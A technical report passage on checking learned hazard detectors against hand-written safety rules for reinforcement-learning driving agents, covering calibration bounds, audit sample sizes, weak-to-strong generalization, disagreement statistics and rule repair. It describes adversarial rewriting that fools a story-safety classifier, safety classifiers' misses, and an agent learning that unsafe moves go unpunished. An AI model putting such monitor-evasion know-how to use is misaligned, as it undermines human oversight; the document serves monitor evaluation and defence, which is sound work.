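*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) uses a method close to the one in this report but stops before reinforcement learning. A rule marked a simulated flight unsafe once sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. A monitor predicted the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead and compared that prediction with the nearest safe and unsafe examples from earlier runs. The researchers calibrated the monitor on 50 unsafe flights, repeated this with ten datasets, and found miss rates within the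 target on 500 test flights.

Feldman and colleagues also tried applying the acceleration limit directly to the predicted state, which raised fewer false alarms than the learned classifier at the same target. The prediction step was useful, but there was no benefit in learning the rule, because it was a single number that the monitor could compute directly. They argue for the learned version when the safety check is too slow for flight, needs privileged information or depends on a pilot's judgement.

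Many recent robot monitors bound the false alarm rate instead. *ReAP* (2026) and *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) set their thresholds from successful or normal runs alone, which are easier to collect than failures. *Robot-WATCHDOG* omits the small-sample correction, so its error level is approximate. A monitor calibrated this way can stay within its false alarm bound and still miss most failures.

Podolinsky and colleagues put bounds on false alarms and missed failures together, counting a failure as caught only if the alarm came no later than the failure. A language model supplied the failure times by watching videos of the robots. If the calibration data can't support both targets, the method returns no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 runs for most targets. On new runs of familiar tasks, both targets held whenever the method returned a threshold. On unfamiliar tasks, the false alarm target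 held in 40% to 86% of runs and the early detection target in 57% to 90%.

### Why reinforcement learning breaks the bound

The drop on unfamiliar tasks occurs because they break an assumption behind conformal bounds. The new case must be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Cases from one drive are not exchangeable in any useful way, so Luo and colleagues took one trajectory per scene. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), whose robot monitor relies on the same assumption, points out that unseen tasks are by definition unavailable for calibration.

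Reinforcement learning breaks it too, because the agent changes its behaviour and so changes which hazards occur. Suppose 95% of the calibration hazards were tailgating, which the detector always catches, and 5% were unsafe lane changes, which it always misses, so the miss rate is 5%. If penalties then teach the agent to stop tailgating, only the lane changes are left and the miss rate is 100%, even though the detector and threshold are the same. The number of missed hazards doesn't rise unless the agent also learns that unsafe lane changes go unpunished.

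Luo and colleagues suggest collecting a new calibration set when conditions shift, which is practical because the method needs only tens of hazards. In a simulator, developers could do this periodically during training, using scenarios driven by the latest version of the agent with the detector's blocking switched off. The bound would then cover that version of the agent but would start to go out of date as soon as training resumed.

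The bound also covers only what is labeled a hazard in the calibration set. If those labels mark when the rule fired, the bound does not cover collisions that the rule misses.

### How many hazards a test needs

The 5% in the example with 19 hazards is an average over all the sets of 19 that the developers might have drawn. They may have drawn an unlucky set, and the chance that the threshold's true miss rate is above 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. Luo and colleagues think the average is good enough for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet. The same concern applies to a company that trains an agent for millions of steps.

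To be confident about a particular threshold, developers have to fix it and then test it on fresh hazards. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n independent hazards is (1 − m)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−mn) when m is small. That chance falls to 5% when mn = ln 20, or about 3. So if the detector catches all n hazards, developers can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/n.

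| Hazards tested, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Ordinary scenarios needed if 1 in 1,000 is hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 300,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 million |

Luo and colleagues give a higher estimate of the number of hazards ordinary testing needs. The general formula they use would require about 600 hazards to establish a 5% miss rate, but 60 are enough if the test has no misses, and about 95 if it has one.

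All the frames from one crash count as a single hazard. Searching for failures in the simulator finds hazards faster, but the bound then applies to the mix of hazards the search produces.

### Searching for rare misses

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran into these limits with a classifier for stories. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the project, which aimed to have a language model continue a story without anyone in it being injured. The model proposed sentences, and the classifier rejected any that scored above a threshold. People supplied the labels, so there was no written rule to compare the classifier with.

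The team chose the lowest threshold that left the quality of the stories almost unchanged, about 0.2%. The scores were not calibrated, because the training data contained extra injuries. If they had been, this threshold would imply that a miss was about 500 times as bad as a false alarm. At this threshold, the first version of the classifier rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences. This mattered little because the language model could generate another sentence, but a car in traffic may not have an equally good alternative.

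The first version of the classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries in about 100,000 random test sentences. The team estimated that filtering cut the share of continuations with an injury from 2.4% to 0.003%. Three later versions, trained on examples written to fool the classifier, each missed 2 or 3 injuries. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the miss rate is 0.26% for 2 misses and 0.32% for 3, so the test results don't distinguish the versions.

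The labels were also uncertain at this level. The researchers considered one of the first version's two misses a clear injury and the other, which implied that a character had died in a past life, only technically an injury. Relabeling the second would halve the measured miss rate.

Random testing was no longer useful, so the team searched for misses deliberately. Contractors took a sentence that described an injury and rewrote it until the classifier scored it as safe. A tool highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements that would lower that score. In an informal trial, one contractor found a successful rewrite every 20 minutes with the suggestions and only one in 3.5 hours without them.

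In this search, contractors took about twice as long to fool the final classifier as the first one, although random tests had shown no difference. They could still fool it, and the time per success can't be converted into a miss rate, because many of the rewritten sentences would almost never come up in ordinary use. Some of the gain may have been specific to this kind of attack, since the final classifier had trained on thousands of examples from the same tool.

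## What the rate of disagreement says about accuracy

Developers can run the rule and the detector on the same scenarios and count how often their verdicts differ. This requires no reference labels, so it is the easiest comparison to make. Some disagreements may be the rule's mistakes, because a detector sometimes correctly classifies cases that were mislabeled in its training data.

### How a detector can be right where its labels were wrong

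Suppose that 3 seconds to collision is the right limit, but the rule uses a noisy reading of the closing speed. A 22 m gap closing at 8 m/s gives 2.75 seconds, so the case is hazardous. In one such case out of five, the reading is too low and the rule marks the case safe. The camera images look the same either way, so the score with the lowest average loss is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector correctly marks all of these cases hazardous, even though 20% of their training labels were wrong.

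If the rule makes an error consistently, however, the detector learns it, because no correct labels offset it. For example, the time-to-collision rule always labels two cars "safe" when they are 20 m apart and both travelling at 20 m/s, even if the car ahead is about to brake.

A rule with exact inputs always gives the same state the same label, so none of its errors are random. They can still look random to a detector if they depend on something missing from the detector's inputs.

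Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compared the two kinds of error in an experiment on science questions. They trained a "student" classifier on imperfect labels from a weaker "supervisor". When the supervisor used a subset of the student's own input features, its errors were easy to imitate and the student hardly improved on it. When they instead flipped correct labels at random to produce the same error rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They also added random flips to one supervisor's labels, and the student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor was without the flips. This suggests that the student averaged out the random errors but kept the supervisor's own.

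The paper is better known for its experiments in which large language models (the students) were trained on labels from small ones (the supervisors). The researchers took the gap between a supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy its student reached with correct labels, and measured how much of it the student closed when trained on the supervisor's labels. On language tasks, students closed more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often closed more than half. On predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually closed only about 10%.

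These students had already learned a great deal from other text. A detector that starts from random weights learns about traffic only from the rule's labels, so it has less knowledge to correct their errors with. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that this matters. Across 12 pairs of language models and 15 tasks, students gained more when their errors before training differed from the supervisor's (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain, or −0.35 after allowing for the accuracy gap between the two models). On questions that the supervisor got wrong but the student could answer when trained on correct labels, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time. Starting a camera-based detector from a network that already recognises vehicles and brake lights would probably help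 in the same way.

### Too many labels and too much training

A simulator can supply millions of labels, but training on more of them can make the detector copy the rule's mistakes more closely. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) analysed a linear student trained on the predictions of a linear teacher. The student beat the teacher only when the number of labels fell within a middle range, because it learned too little from fewer labels and picked up the teacher's noise from more.

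Long training can have a similar effect. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found that when data were plentiful, a student network corrected wrong labels early in training and could then get worse. Burns and colleagues saw large students begin to copy their supervisors' errors before finishing one pass through the training data. On language tasks, stopping when accuracy on correct labels peaked closed 10 percentage points more of the gap than stopping when agreement with the supervisor's labels peaked. Developers who stop training when agreement with the rule peaks may therefore stop too late. A small set of reference labels would give them a better stopping point.

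Other theoretical results show how much the outcome depends on the teacher's errors. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, derived a case where the student's error shrinks in proportion to the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error tenfold cuts the student's a hundredfold. They also found conditions with no improvement. According to *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), an analysis of linear regression, a student can filter out a teacher's random variation, but anything the teacher is structurally unable to represent limits how well the student can do. A rule with no input for braking limits its student in this way.

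How much a student improves on its teacher also depends on the mix of cases in their training data. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied teachers that had learned misleading cues, such as the background in pictures of birds. On four image datasets, students beat these teachers when unusual cases were as rare in the student's data as in the teacher's. The gain shrank as the two proportions diverged, even when the student's data were more balanced. Retraining the student on the cases it was most confident about improved accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

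A hand-written rule has no training data, but a similar effect is possible because developers often tune the rule's cutoff on one mix of scenarios and then use it to label a mix with many more hazards. *Trust Functions* (2026), a paper on learning which of a teacher's labels to trust, notes that confidently wrong labels are especially harmful when the data shift. A yes-or-no rule gives no confidence scores, so its wrong labels look as certain as its correct ones.

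### When differing from the teacher is a gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a theorem that links a student's improvement to how far it departs from its teacher. They call this distance the misfit. Under the theorem's assumptions,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The three quantities are the average squared differences between student and truth, teacher and truth, and student and teacher. The last of these is the misfit, and the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least that amount.

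Suppose, for example, that four scenarios look identical on camera and each has a true collision risk of 0.3, but a graded rule assigns them risks of 0, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. The detector has to give all four the same score, and the score that best fits the rule is the average of the rule's four values, 0.2.

- The rule's error is (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.035.
- The misfit is (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01) ÷ 4 = 0.025.
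- The detector's error is 0.1² = 0.01, which is 0.035 − 0.025.

The detector has removed the scatter in the rule's scores, but it still underestimates the risk by 0.1, as the rule does on average.

In the proof, the student is the point closest to the teacher within the set of functions the student can learn, and the truth lies in the same set. So the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The teacher can be any function, but the student has to meet four conditions.

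| Assumption | In a hazard detector |
|---|---|
| Training minimises squared error on graded values | Labels are usually yes or no, and the loss is usually cross-entropy |
| The set of functions the student can learn is convex, so the average of any two is also in the set | True if developers train only a final linear layer, but not for a whole network |
| The truth is in that set | False if the danger depends on something the detector's inputs don't show |
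| The student finds the best possible fit over all cases | Only approximately true with limited data |

Charikar and colleagues relax the last two assumptions in a second theorem, which adds error terms to the bound. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classifiers trained with cross-entropy. Its theorem concerns the loss, which a detector can reduce without catching any more hazards.

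The extra error terms can be large. In one test on predicting a property of molecules, Charikar and colleagues trained copies of the same student on eight different teachers. In all eight cases, the student's true error was higher than the teacher's error minus the misfit, by 0.04 to 0.17 on errors of 1.07 to 1.24. The teacher's error minus the misfit was still useful for choosing among the students, since the student with the lowest value also had the lowest true error.

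The third assumption is the one most likely to fail for a camera-based detector. Suppose the rule's values of 0, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 were the true risks in the four scenarios, because the risks depended on distances too fine for the camera to show. The detector would still give 0.2 to each, and the misfit would still be 0.025, but all of it would now be error introduced by the detector. Charikar and colleagues found the same reversal when they used a better model to train a worse one. Because the misfit is the same size in both situations, developers need reference labels for some of the cases where the rule and detector differ to tell the two situations apart.

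### An identity for the two error rates

With yes-or-no verdicts, exactly one side is right in each disagreement. Let d be the share of all scenarios on which rule and detector disagree, q the share of those disagreements in which the detector is right, and a the share of all scenarios on which both are wrong. The rule is wrong on the shared errors and on the disagreements that the detector wins. The detector is wrong on the shared errors and on the disagreements that the rule wins. So

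rule's error rate = a + qd

detector's error rate = a + (1 − q)d

Subtracting the second from the first gives

difference = d(2q − 1)

A positive difference means that the detector is more accurate. Errors that both make cancel out, so developers can tell from the disagreements alone which of the two is more accurate and by how much.

Suppose the two disagree on 400 of 10,000 scenarios. The developers adjudicate 100 of the 400, picked at random, and find the detector right in 30. Then d is 0.04, q is about 0.3, and the difference is

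0.04 × (0.6 − 1) = −0.016

The rule is more accurate by an estimated 1.6 percentage points. The standard error of q is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100), or about 0.046, so a 95% confidence interval for q runs from 0.21 to 0.39. That puts the rule's advantage between 0.9 and 2.3 points, assuming the scenarios are independent. The range would be wider if the 100 cases came from only a few original scenarios.

None of this reveals a. The table shows three possibilities that fit the same results.

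| Shared errors (a) | Rule's error rate | Detector's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 11.2% | 12.8% |

If the detector and the rule are never wrong on the same case, the detector makes more than twice as many mistakes as the rule, but if both are wrong on 10% of cases, their error rates are almost equal. A disagreement rate of 4% guarantees only that their error rates are within 4 percentage points of each other.

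If the developers know the rule's error rate from simulated outcomes, they can calculate a minimum for a, the rate of shared errors. The detector can avoid the rule's errors only by disagreeing with it, so a is at least the rule's error rate minus d. If the rule is wrong on 6% of scenarios and the detector disagrees with it on only 4%, both are wrong on at least 2%. Burns and colleagues used similar reasoning when they noticed that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which meant the students must have been copying some errors.

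Mistakes in adjudication also bias the estimate. If reviewers pick the wrong side 10% of the time at random, a true q of 0.25 will look like 0.3, and the rule's true advantage of 2 points will look like 1.6. Random mistakes therefore make the rule and the detector look closer in accuracy than they are. If a reviewer relies on time to collision, their mistakes will favour the rule and overstate its accuracy relative to the detector's.

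### Misses and false alarms

The identity counts a miss and a false alarm equally, so it helps to separate the two kinds of disagreement. Suppose that only the rule gave the alarm in 300 of the 400 disagreements, and only the detector did in the other 100. The random sample contains 75 of the rule-only alarms, with the detector right in 15, and 25 of the detector-only alarms, with the detector right in 15. Scaling these counts up to all 400 disagreements gives the following estimates.

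| In the 400 disagreements | Rule | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 60 | 240 |
| False alarms | 60 | 40 |
| Total errors | 120 | 280 |

The detector has 180 more misses than the rule and 20 fewer false alarms. That makes 160 more errors in total, or 1.6% of the 10,000 scenarios, as before. If a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the 1.6-point difference understates how far the detector is behind the rule.

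### Auditing the cases where both agree

To learn about a, developers have to check cases on which the two agree. In the example, both marked 9,100 scenarios safe and 500 hazardous. Suppose the developers check 300 of the 9,100 at random and find no hazards. By the 3/n rule, up to 1% of the 9,100 could still be hazardous, or about 91 shared misses.

There could be 91 hazards that both the rule and the detector missed, which is more than the 60 that only the rule missed. If all 500 shared alarms were correct and there were no shared misses, there would be 800 hazards, of which the rule would have missed 7.5% and the detector 30%. With 91 shared misses, there would be 891 hazards, of which the rule would have missed 151, or 17%, and the detector 37%. An audit of 300 cases that finds no hazards therefore leaves the rule's miss rate uncertain by more than a factor of two.

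Lowering the limit to about 9 shared misses would require auditing roughly 3,000 cases. That is practical where the simulator can run each scenario to its outcome, though the audit will still miss hazards that the simulator can't represent. Human reviewers would need much longer.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show what determines the number of shared errors. They studied pairs of language models that judged whether claims were true. In terms of hazards, let p₁ and p₂ be the two miss rates and ρ the correlation between the misses. Then the share of hazards that both miss is

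p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the rule misses 10% of hazards and the detector misses 15%. If the misses are independent, both miss 1.5% of hazards and they disagree on 22%. If the detector misses everything the rule misses, both miss 10% and they disagree on 5%. When the miss rates are fixed, fewer disagreements mean more shared misses.

Using a model from a different family as a second judge helped little. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 15 language models. When the two models came from different families, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered as much as the correlation between their errors.

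They also detected some shared errors without labels by showing each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them. The share of pairs on which both models accept both claims is therefore a minimum for the share on which they make the same error. The true share can be much higher, because a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is wrong without contradicting itself.

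A similar check for driving would compare a 20 m gap with a 25 m gap at the same speeds. Marking the smaller gap safe and the larger one hazardous would be a contradiction. The rule can never contradict itself this way, because time to collision always rises with the gap. The check may therefore expose errors that only the detector makes, but not errors it shares with the rule.

### Estimating errors without reference labels

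Statisticians have methods for estimating error rates from verdicts alone. For example, suppose there are 1,000 hazards, and the detector and the rule each miss 20% of them independently and raise no false alarms. The detector flags 800 cases, and the rule flags 640 of those 800. The developers don't know there were 1,000 hazards, but they can see that the rule caught 80% of the cases the detector flagged. If the misses are independent, the rule must also catch about 80% of all hazards.

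False alarms add more unknowns. Hui and Walter (1980) showed that two tests are still enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different rates of disease. For hazards, the tests are the two judges, and the populations could be quiet roads and busy junctions. Each population gives three independent numbers: the shares of cases flagged by both judges, by only the first and by only the second. The resulting six numbers are enough to solve for six unknowns, which are each judge's miss rate and false alarm rate and each population's hazard rate. The method assumes that each judge's error rates are the same in both populations.

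Dawid and Skene (1979) combined verdicts from several judges by repeating two steps. They estimated the likely truth of each case, giving more weight to judges that seemed reliable, and then used the results to update their estimate of each judge's reliability.

Both methods assume that the judges' errors are independent given the true label. Training one judge on the other's labels breaks this assumption. Suppose that, out of 1,000 hazards, the rule and the detector miss the same 200 and flag the same 800. The rule flags every case that the detector flags, so its estimated miss rate is zero, although its real miss rate is 20%. Applying the method to more populations doesn't help, because the two judges agree perfectly in all of them. Gorbett and colleagues make the same general point about estimators of this kind. Some versions allow errors to depend on each other, but they require an assumption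 about the form of the dependence, which developers can't check without reference labels.

Adding more detectors and taking a vote has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote didn't show which one.

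Models can make the same mistakes without an obvious connection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies, with no disclosed link, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Detectors trained on the same rule are directly linked, so a vote among them would mostly count the rule's errors several times.

### The bias from rechecking only disagreements

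Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new test with an older, imperfect one. In discrepant analysis, they run a third test only on samples where the first two disagree. They treat the third test's result as the truth for those samples and the shared result as the truth for the rest.

In the driving example, this would mean assuming that a is zero. The detector agrees with the rule on 96% of scenarios. After adjudication, the developers credit the detector with the 30% of disagreements in which it was right, which raises its apparent accuracy to 97.2%. The rule's apparent accuracy is 98.8%. The gap of 1.6 points is a fair estimate, but both accuracy figures are too high by the percentage of scenarios that both get wrong.

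Rechecking can also only raise the detector's score, because cases on which the two agree stay as they were. Even if the developers settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, about half would be decided in the detector's favor, and its apparent accuracy would rise from 96% to 98%.

Experts typically advise against discrepant analysis because its estimates are biased, according to *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference. The US Food and Drug Administration also gave special attention to discrepant analysis when it covered common inappropriate practices in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007).

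Researchers still use it in different ways. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* (2026) compared two tests for respiratory viruses, ran a third on the samples that gave conflicting results, and used the majority result of the three as the standard for judging both tests. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (2026) also had conflicting samples rerun, by laboratory staff who did not know the original results, but reported the new results separately and left the main agreement figures unchanged.

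Developers of hazard detectors could follow the second approach and report "96% agreement with the rule" alongside the adjudication results, without combining them into an accuracy figure. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* (2024) similarly recommends "positive agreement" and "negative agreement" over terms that imply a known truth when the comparison test is imperfect.

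A better design also checks some of the agreements. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* develops Meier's 1998 suggestion to apply the third test to all conflicting samples and a random sample of the rest. The paper provides estimates and confidence intervals for this design without assuming that the tests' errors are independent. The audit of 300 shared safe verdicts applies the same idea to driving. A full estimate would also need an audit of the 500 shared alarms, since some may be false.

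### Estimating whether each verdict is correct

Audits give error rates for a whole group of cases, whereas Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, estimate the chance that each verdict is wrong. They worked with classifiers that label exchanges with a language model as safe or unsafe. Because a wrong safe verdict is a miss and a wrong unsafe verdict is a false alarm, they trained a separate error estimator for each kind of verdict.

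Each estimator is a logistic regression on the classifier's internal activity, followed by Platt scaling. It learns from examples with reference labels, which in this study came from a language model applying a written policy. When the estimated chance that a verdict is correct falls below 50%, the system reverses the verdict without changing the classifier.

Sandoval and Topcu tested three classifiers on two datasets, with ten random data splits for each combination. Using separate estimators gave better agreement with the reference labels than using a single shared one in all 60 comparisons. The table compares the original classifiers with the corrected ones.

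| Classifier and dataset | Agreement with reference labels | Share of misses caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama-Guard-3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
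| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

Some of this gain comes from adapting the classifiers to a policy they had not been trained to enforce. A detector whose training labels already reflect the right definition of a hazard would gain less. The language model that supplied the labels also makes mistakes. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the results against human labels instead, agreement improved in four of the six combinations.

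The classifier's internal activity helped most in detecting misses. Estimators that used only the classifier's final score detected a smaller share of misses in every comparison, by 9 to 49 percentage points, because the classifier had confidently scored many of the missed cases as safe. Developers who audit only cases with scores near the threshold would therefore overlook many misses.

The same method could estimate how often both judges missed a hazard in the driving example. The developers would fit the estimator for safe verdicts, then average its error estimates over the 9,100 cases that both judges marked safe. The labels used to fit it would have to come from outcomes or review. If they came from the rule, the estimator would learn to predict where the detector disagrees with the rule, and reversing those verdicts would restore the rule's mistakes.

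The estimator also needs examples of the errors it is supposed to find. The 100 adjudicated disagreements include 60 hazards that the detector missed, but the rule caught all of them. The audit of 300 shared safe verdicts found no hazards, so the developers have no example of a hazard that both missed. They would first have to find some, for instance by searching the simulator for crashes that neither flagged.

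## Examining individual disagreements and repairing the rule or the detector

In the driving example, developers reviewed 100 disagreements and found the detector right in 30. These counts let them compare error rates, but to repair the rule or the detector, they need to know what went wrong in each case.

| Alarm from | What the review finds | Diagnosis | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | The case was hazardous | The detector missed a hazard | Train on more cases like it, or lower the threshold |
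| Rule only | The case was safe | The rule raised a false alarm | Narrow the rule, relabel and retrain |
| Detector only | The case was hazardous | The rule missed a hazard | Broaden the rule, relabel and retrain |
| Detector only | The case was safe | The detector raised a false alarm | Train on more safe cases like it, or raise the threshold |
| Either | Hazardous and safe cases look the same to the detector | The detector's input lacked the needed information | Add a sensor or a longer history |
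| Either | The answer depends on how the reviewer reads the definition | The definition of hazard is unclear | Rewrite the definition and review the case again |

A missing input may explain some of the detector's 70 errors in that sample. To check, developers can look for pairs of scenarios with nearly identical camera frames but different outcomes, which the detector will not learn to tell apart with more training.

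When a definition is unclear, reviewers can mistake a correct alarm for a false one. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) notes that researchers have no agreed danger threshold for moderately low times to collision, and that many events below 1.5 seconds end safely. Suppose a driver brakes with 1.4 seconds left and avoids a crash. A reviewer who judges by the recorded outcome will call the rule's alarm false. But in the car example braking counts as an intervention, and without it the cars would have collided, so the alarm was correct. Developers who narrowed the rule to fit this reviewer's labels would remove correct alarms.

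### A review procedure

1. Sample from both directions. Only 25 of the 100 cases were detector-only alarms, so a developer who wants to study the rule's misses should draw more of these and reweight the counts afterwards.
2. Replay the scenario from the moment of the disagreement, with the intervention switched off. If other road users behave randomly, replay it many times.
3. Extend the horizon, in case the harm comes just after the simulation would normally stop.
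4. Vary one factor at a time and hold everything else fixed.
5. Assign a cause from the table.
6. Repair the rule or the detector. A change to the rule means relabelling all the training scenarios, not just the reviewed ones.
7. Retest on scenarios that played no part in the review, and count misses and false alarms separately.

In the braking-car example, the two cars are again 20 m apart, both travelling at 20 m/s, when the brake lights of the car ahead come on. The detector raises an alarm, but the time-to-collision rule does not. In the replay, the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the following car does not react, and they collide, so the rule has missed a hazard.

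Next, the developers vary only how hard the car ahead brakes.

| Braking | Time until collision |
|---|---|
| None | No collision |
| 2 m/s² | 4.5 s |
| 4 m/s² | 3.2 s |
| 6 m/s² | 2.6 s |
| 8 m/s² | 2.2 s |

With a 3-second horizon, the reference label changes at a braking deceleration of about 4.4 m/s². In the longer simulation, gentler braking also ends in a collision if the following car never reacts. Before changing any code, the developers should decide whether the definition should count a collision after 3.2 seconds.

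They can also test the brake lights and the braking separately. In one variant the car brakes with its lights off, and in another the lights come on but the car holds its speed, as when a driver rests a foot on the pedal. If the detector raises an alarm only in the second variant, it is responding to the lights alone. It classified the original case correctly, but it will raise a false alarm whenever a driver touches the pedal without slowing down.

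One repair is to include acceleration in the rule, so that it marks a case hazardous when

gap < 3 × closing speed + ½ × (b + a) × 3²

Here b is the braking of the car ahead and a is the acceleration of the following car. In the example, the right-hand side is 0 + ½ × 8 × 9 = 36 m, so a 20 m gap is hazardous. The formula is slightly too strict because the car ahead stops after 2.5 seconds, which makes the true limit 35 m.

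A broader repair would assume that the car ahead might brake at any moment. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (Laughter, 2026) applied this idea to 745,540 moments of car-following on an expressway in Nanjing. In 51% of them the following car was no faster than the car ahead, so time to collision gave no warning. The paper then simulated the car ahead braking at 6 m/s² and the following car braking equally hard after a one-second reaction time. About 14% of the moments that time to collision classed as safe would have ended in a collision, whether the cutoff was 1.25, 1.5 or 4 seconds.

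These collisions were calculated, not recorded. A rule based on them would raise an alarm at about one in seven moments of ordinary traffic, which is probably too often for a detector that blocks actions. The narrower repair raises an alarm only after braking has started, so it gives less warning but far fewer alarms. Laughter also reports a simulation that varied only the following car's acceleration, with the gap and braking fixed. The collision rate rose with acceleration, which is a good reason to include *a* in the formula.

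After the repair, the detector needs retraining even though it was right about this case. Its training data contain other braking scenarios that the old rule labelled safe, and those labels trained it not to raise an alarm. The retest should include plenty of gentle braking, where the new rule is most likely to raise false alarms.

### Repairing rules automatically

*AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that automatically repairs safety rules for agents built on language models. The system starts with rules written by experts and records of an agent's actions, called traces, that people have labeled safe or unsafe. It broadens the rules when they miss an unsafe trace and narrows them when they flag a safe one.

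Each rule combines yes-or-no tests, such as whether an action deletes files or whether a robot is near a danger zone. Each kind of agent has 16 to 24 tests. The system narrows a rule by adding a condition or an exception, and broadens the rules by dropping a condition or adding a separate rule. In the paper's example, a rule that flags every network call wrongly flags scripts that run a package manager, so the system adds an exception for them. The rule also misses a script that sends out credentials by another route, so the system adds a second rule that flags scripts that read credentials and contact an outside host.

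Trying every combination of tests and edits would take too long. AutoSpec narrows the search with inductive logic programming, a technique that looks for a short logical formula to fit a set of examples. It looks for the smallest combination of tests that is true of the missed unsafe traces and false of the false alarms. The system then

- turns those tests into candidate edits,
- scores each candidate on all the labelled traces, mainly by F1,
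- keeps the best one if it improves on the current rules, and
- repeats the process with the mistakes that remain.

Some candidates combine several edits, because an edit that fixes a miss can create new false alarms. When the researchers allowed only single edits, the final F1 score for agents that run code was 0.72 instead of 0.98.

The data were 191 traces of agents running Python code (91 unsafe) and 100 traces of simulated household robots (52 unsafe). The table compares AutoSpec with the expert rules, a language model that saw ten labelled examples, and a version of AutoSpec that ranked the tests by simple statistics.

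| Method | Python: false alarms | Python: misses | Household: false alarms | Household: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 31 | 1 | 0 | 35 |
| Language model | 0 | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| AutoSpec without the logic search | 0 | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| AutoSpec | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The expert rules were much too broad for one kind of agent and much too narrow for the other, and AutoSpec corrected both problems. However, the paper describes these results as coming from held-out traces, but the household figures cover all 52 unsafe traces in the data. In a separate, cleaner experiment, the researchers revised the rules on 70% of the traces and tested them on the other 30%, which gave F1 scores of 0.957 for Python and 0.842 for the household robots. In the household test, which had only about 30 traces, the rules missed 11% of the unsafe traces and 20% of their alarms were false.

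The Python result may also overstate performance, because a language model wrote the safe traces and was instructed to avoid triggering the security tests that the rules are made from. Real safe traces would probably be harder to tell apart from unsafe ones.

AutoSpec needs labelled traces because it detects a mistake only when the rules conflict with a person's label. Developers of a hazard detector could give it their adjudicated disagreements, but these leave out errors that the rule and the detector share, so the developers would need to add cases from an audit of the agreements. AutoSpec also can't invent a new test. Without a test for braking, no edit would make a rule catch the braking car. Ma and colleagues suggest using the mistakes that remain at the end as a guide to which tests are missing.

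Repairing rules has the advantage that people can read the result. Ten practitioners rated AutoSpec's rules 4.83 out of 5 for how easy they were to modify, compared with 2.73 for the language-model classifier.

### When the rules and the score both miss

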